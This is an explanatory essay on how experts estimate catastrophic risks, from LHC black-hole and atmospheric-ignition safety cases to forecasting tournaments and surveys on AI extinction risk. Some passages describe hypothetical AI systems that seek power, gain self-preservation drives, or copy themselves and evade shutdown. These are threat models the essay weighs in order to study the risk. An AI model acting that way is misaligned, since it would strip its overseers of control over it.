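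In 2005, five years after the American collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The physicists had not allowed for the anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because nobody is left to observe a planet that was destroyed. The corrected argument put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held. One case is weak evidence about P(X | not A), but it shows that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

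Most of the concern about the LHC was over black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the safety case kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group answered that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody has observed. In 2004 a respected physicist questioned whether Hawking radiation happens, and CERN asked for an argument that didn't depend on it.

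In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that several different theories imply that black holes made in a particle collider would decay rapidly. If those theories are wrong and the black holes last, the Earth's survival still rules out danger from charged ones, because the Earth would stop any charged black hole made by a cosmic ray. A black hole could be dangerous only if it lost its charge but never evaporated, and current physics gives no reason to expect that combination.

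In their last defence, they allow for stable, neutral black holes and calculate how fast these would grow. By Johnson's account, a black hole would need billions of years to threaten the Earth if spacetime has nine or more dimensions, but perhaps only 300,000 years if it has five. In the fast cases, cosmic rays would also have made such black holes in white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, and the black holes would have destroyed those stars long ago. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are far too old for this to have happened. In the 300,000-year case, these stars are much better evidence of safety than the collider's own record, since a few decades without an accident would be almost no evidence at all.

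The astronomical evidence has limits. Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), explains that neutron stars, which are denser than white dwarfs, have magnetic fields that could slow incoming cosmic rays below the relevant energies. Some white dwarfs have the same problem, and others may not be dense enough to trap a black hole, so only some white dwarfs count as evidence. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga, in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), argued that very small black holes might interact with matter more weakly than Giddings and Mangano assumed, and so pass through the stars. Johnson says Giddings and Mangano answered some of Plaga's points but not all.

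### The estimate of 1 in 10⁴⁰

According to Johnson, physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano mentioned a figure below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Johnson explains in a footnote that this was the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of nature allowed dangerous black holes, not the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth.

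Evidence that strong would be conclusive if the calculation behind it were certain to be right. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a mistake that would let the star survive even in a dangerous universe. The star then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving in such a universe, so seeing it can reduce the odds of danger by a factor of only about a thousand. Observing more white dwarfs would add little evidence, because the same mistake would apply to them all.

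Ord and colleagues criticised the published safety case on similar grounds. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't be the final word.

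Physicists can reply that they had given such an argument. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) says that black holes should decay, and that if some were stable, the Earth or other bodies would stop those made by cosmic rays. The astronomical evidence does not depend on the theory of decay, and black holes would probably still decay if the astronomy were wrong. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety reviews, told an interviewer that each new worry "always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument".

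The reply is a good one, and illustrative numbers show how much difference it can make. Suppose the astronomical argument, taken alone, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. For a disaster to follow, the LHC must be able to make black holes (say 1 in 100), they must fail to decay (1 in 1,000), and they must also be neutral and grow quickly (1 in 10). That gives a 1 in a million chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and 1 in a billion overall, or 6.5 expected deaths. But if each of the three physical guesses were ten times higher, the overall chance would be 1 in a million, or 6,500 expected deaths, which is over the limit. The dispute is therefore mostly about physics, and physicists are best placed to judge those numbers.

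They had a stake in the result, though. All five members of the safety group, including Mangano, came from CERN's theory division, and Ellis called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". Multiple arguments reduce the chance of error much more when they are independent than when they share authors, assumptions and a desired answer.

CERN's public statements were also more confident than the research. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance", the safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then described the group's report as "proof". In 2007 CERN's chief scientist told a reporter that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero rather than very small. He worried that the public would hear "very small" as an admission of danger. He may have been right, but the official answer broke Cromwell's rule and left out the chance of a mistake.

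### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at a meeting in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss this with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. The two decided they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theory division at Los Alamos, thought the danger remote, and according to Nautilus he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by the time the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

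The best-known written calculation, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after that test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they touched and that each fusion would release as much energy as possible.

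Losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and even if one did, they expected another cooling effect to stop the reaction. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller was less cautious later. Time's *The Work of Many Men* quotes him as saying that Konopinski had proved that such a reaction "could not spread under any circumstances".

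Bethe (1946) had already argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins". He put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, and even at 20 million degrees the likeliest reactions take millions or billions of years. He treated the stars only as supplementary evidence because physicists had worked out their internal temperatures from theory. He also acknowledged that some scientists might see a remote chance that theoretical physics was wrong on a point that mattered.

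In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the missing measurements. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the 1946 calculation had assumed. So the argument had a gap in 1945, and the measurements that filled it strengthened the conclusion.

In another fusion calculation, Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. An error of that size, a factor of two to four, would have wiped out the safety factor of 1.6 at the highest temperatures. It would have made no difference at a million degrees, where the margin was many powers of ten and so gave protection even against mistakes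 that nobody had thought of.

According to a much-repeated story, Compton approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster. The story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives the figure as slightly less than 1 in 3 million, while Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives three in one million, about nine times higher. The 1946 calculation contains no probability. When the story resurfaced in 1975, Bethe replied that there had been "no chance whatever". Compton's supposed figure is poor evidence of what the scientists believed. Even if he did give it, it could hardly have included the chance that the whole analysis was wrong.

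### When the calculation says doom

The formula works the same way for arguments that end in near-certain disaster. Suppose someone has an argument that humanity has a 99.9% chance of dying out. They think there is a 10% chance that the argument fails, and if it does, they would put the risk at 20%. The overall probability is

0.999 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.919

or about 92%. That is still a terrible prospect, but the chance of survival has gone from 0.1% to about 8%, eighty times higher. Only a tenth of a percentage point of that comes from cases where the argument is right. Nearly all of it comes from cases where the argument is wrong, so a person deciding how to spend their effort should look hard for what would help in those cases. An answer of 99.9% overall would require almost complete confidence in the argument as well as in its conclusion. Few arguments about a new technology deserve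 that, especially ones that nobody has been able to test.

### Multiplying steps

Forecasters who have no physics to calculate from often break a disaster into steps, estimate each one and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for AI in 2021. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
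| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Readers can see exactly which steps they disagree with. For example, someone who gives the first step a probability of 100% and accepts the other probabilities gets 7.9%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%.

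Yudkowsky has criticised estimates of this type for what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, because people are reluctant to give any single step a probability close to one. Ten steps at 80% each give the whole event a probability of 11%. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each and arrived at 2%, but Trump won. Surviving the early stages would show that Trump was stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones should have been well above 50%.

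The method can also exaggerate a danger. If safety requires six things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of disaster is 74%. Whether the steps lead to disaster or to safety, the forecaster should check that each one is necessary and that its probability is conditional on the earlier ones. Carlsmith's list does reasonably well on the second check, since he made his probabilities conditional and gave the last one 95%. It does less well on the first because it covers only one kind of AI disaster and stops at 2070, so its product of 5% is not an upper limit on the risk from AI.

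Uncertainty about the probability of each step leads to a different argument for a low number. Suppose there are six steps, and each probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The average for each step is 50%, so the average risk is 1.6%. That average depends heavily on the 1 in 64 chance that all six probabilities are high, in which case the risk is 53%. The median risk is only 0.07%, and the risk is below 1% in almost nine cases out of ten. One could argue from this that we probably live in a low-risk world and that the 1.6% is misleading.

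The first half of that conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the second doesn't. A person who has to act without knowing which case is real should use the average, just as someone with a 1 in 64 chance of holding a loaded gun shouldn't treat it as unloaded just because it probably is unloaded. The gap between the median and the average is a good reason to find out which steps have high probabilities. The result also depends on the six probabilities being independent. If they are instead either all 10% or all 90%, the average risk is 27%. The steps in an AI disaster probably do share causes, such as how capable the systems are and how carefully people test them.

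### Limits from humanity's survival

Researchers can estimate an upper limit on the total extinction risk from natural hazards from how long humans have survived, without modelling each hazard. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) do this in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, based on Homo sapiens having existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than 1 in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be 10%, so a higher risk is unlikely but far from impossible.

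Applying the same reasoning to the 2-million-year record of the genus Homo gives the limit of 1 in 870,000 per year that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Natural causes can therefore account for very little of Ord's 1 in 6. The limit for Homo sapiens alone is safer to use, however, because the genus has survived while most of its species have died out.

The objection that Tegmark and Bostrom raised about colliders applies here too. If a million planets each had a species like ours with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 20,000, about 45 of the species would be left after 200,000 years. Each of them might think itself safe because it had survived so long.

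The length of the record is still some evidence of a low risk, however. If the risk were that high, far more species would reach an age of 20,000 years than 200,000, but we find ourselves at the later age. This argument is weaker if a species needs close to 200,000 years to develop people who can ask the question. Tegmark and Bostrom used a similar idea for planets. If something often destroyed planets, most observers would live on ones that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such destruction is rare.

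Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the selection effect and judged it unlikely to change their limits. They also compared the limits with the extinction rates of other mammals, which avoid this effect because our existence doesn't depend on those species surviving. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which is consistent with a low natural extinction risk for humans.

The method sets a much weaker limit on the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for only about eighty years. By the same 10% standard, humanity's survival over that period rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35, which is 25,000 times higher than the limit from the genus Homo.

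## Tournaments and surveys of extinction forecasts

Hazards such as nuclear weapons and AI have too short a history to learn much from, and their risk depends on what people do, so researchers mostly ask people for estimates. The largest forecasting tournament on the subject is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

### What a superforecaster's record covers

Superforecasters are the people who did best in forecasting contests run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in the early 2010s. The questions covered events such as changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe, usually no more than a year or two ahead. The Good Judgment Project was the winning team. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of pooling forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It also did 60% better than the simple average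 of untrained forecasters working alone.

That record is impressive, but it is little evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. When an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 40%, 1% and 1 in a million are all on the right side of 50%. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the 2022 tournament, says in an interview that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80% (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

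Testing much smaller probabilities would take an enormous number of questions. Suppose a forecaster says "1 in a million" about many unrelated events that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so her forecasts are too low by a factor of 100. She would have to answer about 30,000 such questions to have a 95% chance that at least one of the events happens. That would take three centuries at a hundred questions a year.

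Researchers also disagree about what the contests measured. Hauenstein and colleagues argued in 2024 that the apparent benefits of training and teamwork came partly from people choosing which questions to answer and when. The Mack Institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* replies that choosing well is itself a forecasting skill, and proposes a new contest in which everyone answers the same questions at the same time. Either way, this skill is of little use for forecasting extinction by 2100, because a forecaster can't skip the question or wait for late news.

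### How the tournament worked

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these figures are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI. Each field had few experts. For example, only 29 AI experts and 14 nuclear experts gave estimates for their own subjects.

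In the first stage, participants made forecasts alone. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words.

The organisers set aside money to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and gave cash prizes for the comments that teammates voted most useful. Neither method works for a forecast about 2100, since few people care about a small bonus at the end of the century, and nobody could collect one after an extinction. For these questions, participants gave their own estimates without payment, then earned money for predicting what the superforecasters and the other experts would say.

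This technique, reciprocal scoring, relies on a well-chosen group coming close to the truth, so that the best guess at the group's answer is also the best guess at the right one. Karger and his colleagues had tested it on 1,500 members of the public with short-range questions. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people who got no reward. The method's weakness is that a participant who thinks the whole group shares a mistake earns more by predicting the mistake than by avoiding it. The organisers therefore based their main results on the unpaid estimates.

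The median estimates of extinction by 2100 were:

| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The figures for AI and nuclear war come from experts in those fields. The agreement in the last row is some evidence that experts don't exaggerate every danger. Both groups could start from a historical rate for asteroids and similar hazards, but no such rate exists for the hazards they disagreed about.

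The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about how fast AI would improve than about what advanced AI would do to the world. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. But AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters put the chance at 2% or 3%.

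People who gave high estimates of extinction risk from AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Karger attributes this to some people seeing the world as fragile and others as resilient. The pattern could be justified, since advances in AI might make biological weapons easier to build. It could also come from temperament, and the data can't separate the two.

According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. That would favour the lower estimates if predicting other people's answers takes the same skill as predicting events. But most participants had low estimates, and people tend to assume that others think as they do, so participants with low estimates had an advantage in predicting everyone else's.

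### What the medians hide

Superforecasters' highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. If the highest were 10%, for example, the lowest nonzero estimate would be 1 in a trillion. Other superforecasters gave exactly zero, though some may have been rounding down.

AI experts' answers to the same question were closer together, nearly all between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. But their answers for extinction by 2030 spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude. Almost everyone agreed that it was very unlikely, but they disagreed about what number that meant. Part of the spread may reflect how people use small numbers, especially since members of the public changed their estimates enormously when the organisers changed the answer format.

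When answers are this far apart, the method of combining them matters. The median is the middle answer, so it would not change if a superforecaster moved from 1 in a million to zero. An ordinary average depends mostly on the few highest answers. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, gives every factor of ten equal weight, but a single zero makes the result zero. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical participant but a poor guide to how much money to spend on a risk, because it does not reflect how high the highest estimates are.

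### Why so few people changed their minds

Before any discussion, the median estimate of extinction from AI was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by less than a fifth on the log-odds scale. As a commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts' median could have fallen partly because of who left rather than because people changed their minds.

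Shared evidence alone wouldn't have closed the gap, because two people who read the same argument and agree on its strength shift their log-odds by the same amount. They should move closer if each treats the other's opinion as evidence. Someone at 0.38% has a reason to move up when a careful person who has seen the same material says 3%, unless they can identify that person's mistake. Few participants seem to have treated each other's opinions this way. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

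Karger and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. People can do this more freely when they forecast distant events, because the result won't embarrass them. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the distant dates.

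The explanation is plausible, but the main evidence for it is weak. Someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2060s should also give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The lack of feedback also protects a superforecaster who says 0.38% from embarrassment as much as an expert who says 3%, and even survival to 2100 would barely favour one forecast over the other.

Several participants blamed the format. One said that a single forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes, and that replies from teammates often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Others thought written comments were the wrong medium for such a complicated subject, or that the teams encouraged people to defend their own side. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the discussion was spread too thinly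 over 59 questions, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look at it closely. When one person doubted that an AI could ever understand causality, he had some success by pointing to research on the subject.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the complaint about format in a follow-up project. In it, 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it spent eight weeks on that subject alone, with video calls and visiting experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant about 30. The two groups' median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 started at 0.1% and 25% and hardly changed. Karger concludes that lack of engagement doesn't explain the disagreement.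 That seems right for these 22 people, but the organisers had picked them because they disagreed so strongly, and people with milder views might be easier to persuade.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best one they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, partly because each side thought the events that would move it most were unlikely. For example, the sceptics gave a 1% chance that an independent body would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, they should lower it only to about 0.09%, because their present estimate has to equal the average of the two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is.

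Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. That question also covered outcomes short of extinction, including cases in which half the population died and the survivors were much worse off, so the longer period only partly explains why the sceptics' figure rose from 0.1% to 30%. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out other species fairly quickly. An event before 2030 is unlikely to settle that disagreement.

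### Checking the near-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public.

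However, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The rules are useless as guides to extinction for the same reason, since a forecast of no change would be right every year until extinction happened. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the rule that trends would continue.

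Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened on three standard tests, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
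| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But faster progress in language models probably explains most of these results, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise that favours the experts by a factor of perhaps three or four.

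The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In these cases the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology.

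None of this does much to settle who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk. A few dozen questions measure skill imprecisely, so the analysis could have missed a weak correlation. A more basic difficulty is that, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried barely differed in their forecasts for the next few years. Checking such similar forecasts against events does little to show which group is right about 2100.

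The results on AI give the superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates a little. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as a person across most mental work, would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. On these figures, even a superforecaster who became sure that AI was coming sooner would still give only a third of the AI experts' estimate. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

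### Surveys of AI experts

A tournament takes months, so most estimates from AI researchers come from questionnaires. The research group AI Impacts runs the largest ones, writing to thousands of people who have published at major machine-learning conferences. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. By contrast, 59 respondents at a meeting of people who work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction by 2100.

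The surveys also differ in who answers them. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is negligible is unlikely to make a career of preventing it. The 2022 tournament had a milder form of this selection problem. About 42% of its experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. Three superforecasters told Karger that they were staying away because they didn't think the risks were serious. Selection could also have worked in the other direction, since Karger thinks that some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to join.

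Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers and engineers about the beliefs behind their views. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users could always switch off and thought talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other thought advanced systems would develop drives of their own, including self-preservation.

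Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think that a 20% estimate exaggerates a risk and that the risk would still deserve attention at 2%.

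The least worried respondents also knew the least about research on AI safety. Many were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, but a table in the paper implies at least 37%.) Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. That might help, but causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample was also small and selective. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people contacted replied, and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

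A better sample would fix some of these problems and show more reliably what AI researchers think. It would not measure the risk itself, because adding respondents doesn't correct a mistake they all share. If the tournament had recruited ten thousand superforecasters in 2022, their median forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad would have been very precise but probably still far too low. The margins of error that surveys report don't account for shared mistakes either. In the tournament, the upper end of the 95% interval for the superforecasters' median risk of extinction was only about twice the lower end. That interval describes how precisely the organisers had measured the median superforecaster's opinion, and the actual risk could be far above or below it.

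The similarity of estimates across surveys of experts is not very reassuring, because the experts may agree as a result of having read the same numbers. Karger mentions the resemblance between his experts' estimates and earlier ones as a reason to worry less about who took part. But the tournament gave participants background material that included earlier estimates, and some participants cited Ord's figures in their arguments.

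Even so, the estimates can show whether a decision depends on who is right. The economist Matt Clancy used them to ask whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm, given the dangerous technologies it might produce. His answer depended heavily on whether he used the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'. In such cases, Karger advises being less confident in the conclusion. He doesn't recommend averaging the two groups' forecasts, because the true risk may lie outside the range of both.

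## Experiments on how the question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 912 college graduates the 2022 tournament's questions about extinction. When asked for percentages, the median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%, and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The researchers later showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was then 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

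An answer of 1 in 15 million is 750,000 times lower than 5%. On the log-odds scale, that is more than twice as far as the astronomer's estimate moved after her first set of measurements of the asteroid, even though the graduates had learned only how often other unlikely things happen.

### Two changes at once

The ten examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in your lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The second survey therefore differed from the first in two ways, and either could explain the drop.

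The odds format alone could have caused the difference. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, as in election forecasts, and see "1 in X" when they read about lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write 1% on one form and 1 in a million on the other, and mean the same thing by both. The examples alone could also have caused it, by showing people how far below 1% a probability can be or by giving them a small number to stay close to. Both medians were within a factor of three of the odds for the newborn president.

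To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples, researchers would need to randomly assign people to see percentages or odds, with or without examples. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggests two useful variations, one that writes the same rare events as percentages, so that lightning becomes 0.0003%, and one that gives odds with everyday examples, such as a 1 in 6 roll of a die. The graduates also all answered in percentages first, so some may have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again.

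In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger described a later version in which the researchers removed the rarest examples. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have had no idea how small the risk was, or they may have meant "as unlikely as anything you've got". Either way, their answers depended on which examples the researchers had included.

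The answer format also seems to matter. In three experiments on unlikely hazards, psychologists got very different estimates from scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and the difference remained when they showed people other risks for comparison. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary of a survey of about 570 people, the answers also varied with whether people used a text box, a slider or buttons.

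*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2018 survey in which 395 Americans typed their answers as percentages. Their median for extinction within 100 years was 5%, the same as the graduates' first answer. Of the respondents, 20% typed exactly zero, 12% typed exactly 1%, and only 4% typed anything in between. Many who typed zero were probably rounding down, since few people think of typing 0.01 into a box marked "percent".

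The year before, Spencer Greenberg had asked about the next 50 years and offered a list of 18 answers, six of them below 1%. He put the same wording to two samples of more than 200 people and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%. A likely explanation is that about half of each sample chose one of the tiny options and most of the rest chose 1% or more. A few extra people on one side could then move the median from one group of answers to the other.

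Respondents to the 2018 survey had a median confidence of 65 out of 100 in their 100-year estimates, and the most common rating was 100. One commenter on the survey suggests that someone can be certain extinction is "very unlikely" without knowing whether that means 1% or 1 in a million. Karger gives a similar example from a New York Times podcast, in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI. When the interviewer asked if she meant a 0% chance of extinction, she put it at about 15%.

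The lower answers are not necessarily better. A total risk of 1 in 15 million is about 600 times lower than the tournament's median of 0.004% for asteroids and other causes outside human control alone. The graduates' answers were more consistent about the relative size of the risks. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, although both medians were far lower in the second.

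Nobody knows how much the format affects experts. When Karger gave that interview in 2024, his institute had not repeated the test on them or on superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be huge. Another commenter imagined superforecasters' estimates dropping by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. The median estimates for extinction from AI would then be about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for experts, making experts the less worried group. The format may also have shaped experts' existing views, since most of the estimates they have read are in percentages.

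### Described and experienced risks

Psychologists have long studied how people respond to small probabilities by offering them gambles. When psychologists describe a gamble, for example as a 1% chance of winning £100, people tend to choose as though the chance were higher than 1%. When people learn the odds by trying a gamble many times, they tend to choose as though rare outcomes were even rarer than they are. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, summarise this research and note conflicting results from at least one study.

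Small samples explain part of the second result. Someone who tries an option 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing an outcome that happens 1% of the time. Even when people also have a full description of the odds, their experience often influences them more. A 2013 review of research on floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards found that personal experience strongly affected how people saw a risk, and that they barely considered its likelihood.

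Nobody has experienced human extinction, so this research suggests that people will mostly ignore it. But a survey question is a description, and may have the opposite effect. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. The graduates' 5% could partly result from being asked. However, the gambling experiments are only indirect evidence of that, because they measure choices rather than probability estimates. A person can know that the chance of winning £100 is 1% and still pay £2 for that chance.

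### The Extinction Gambling Task

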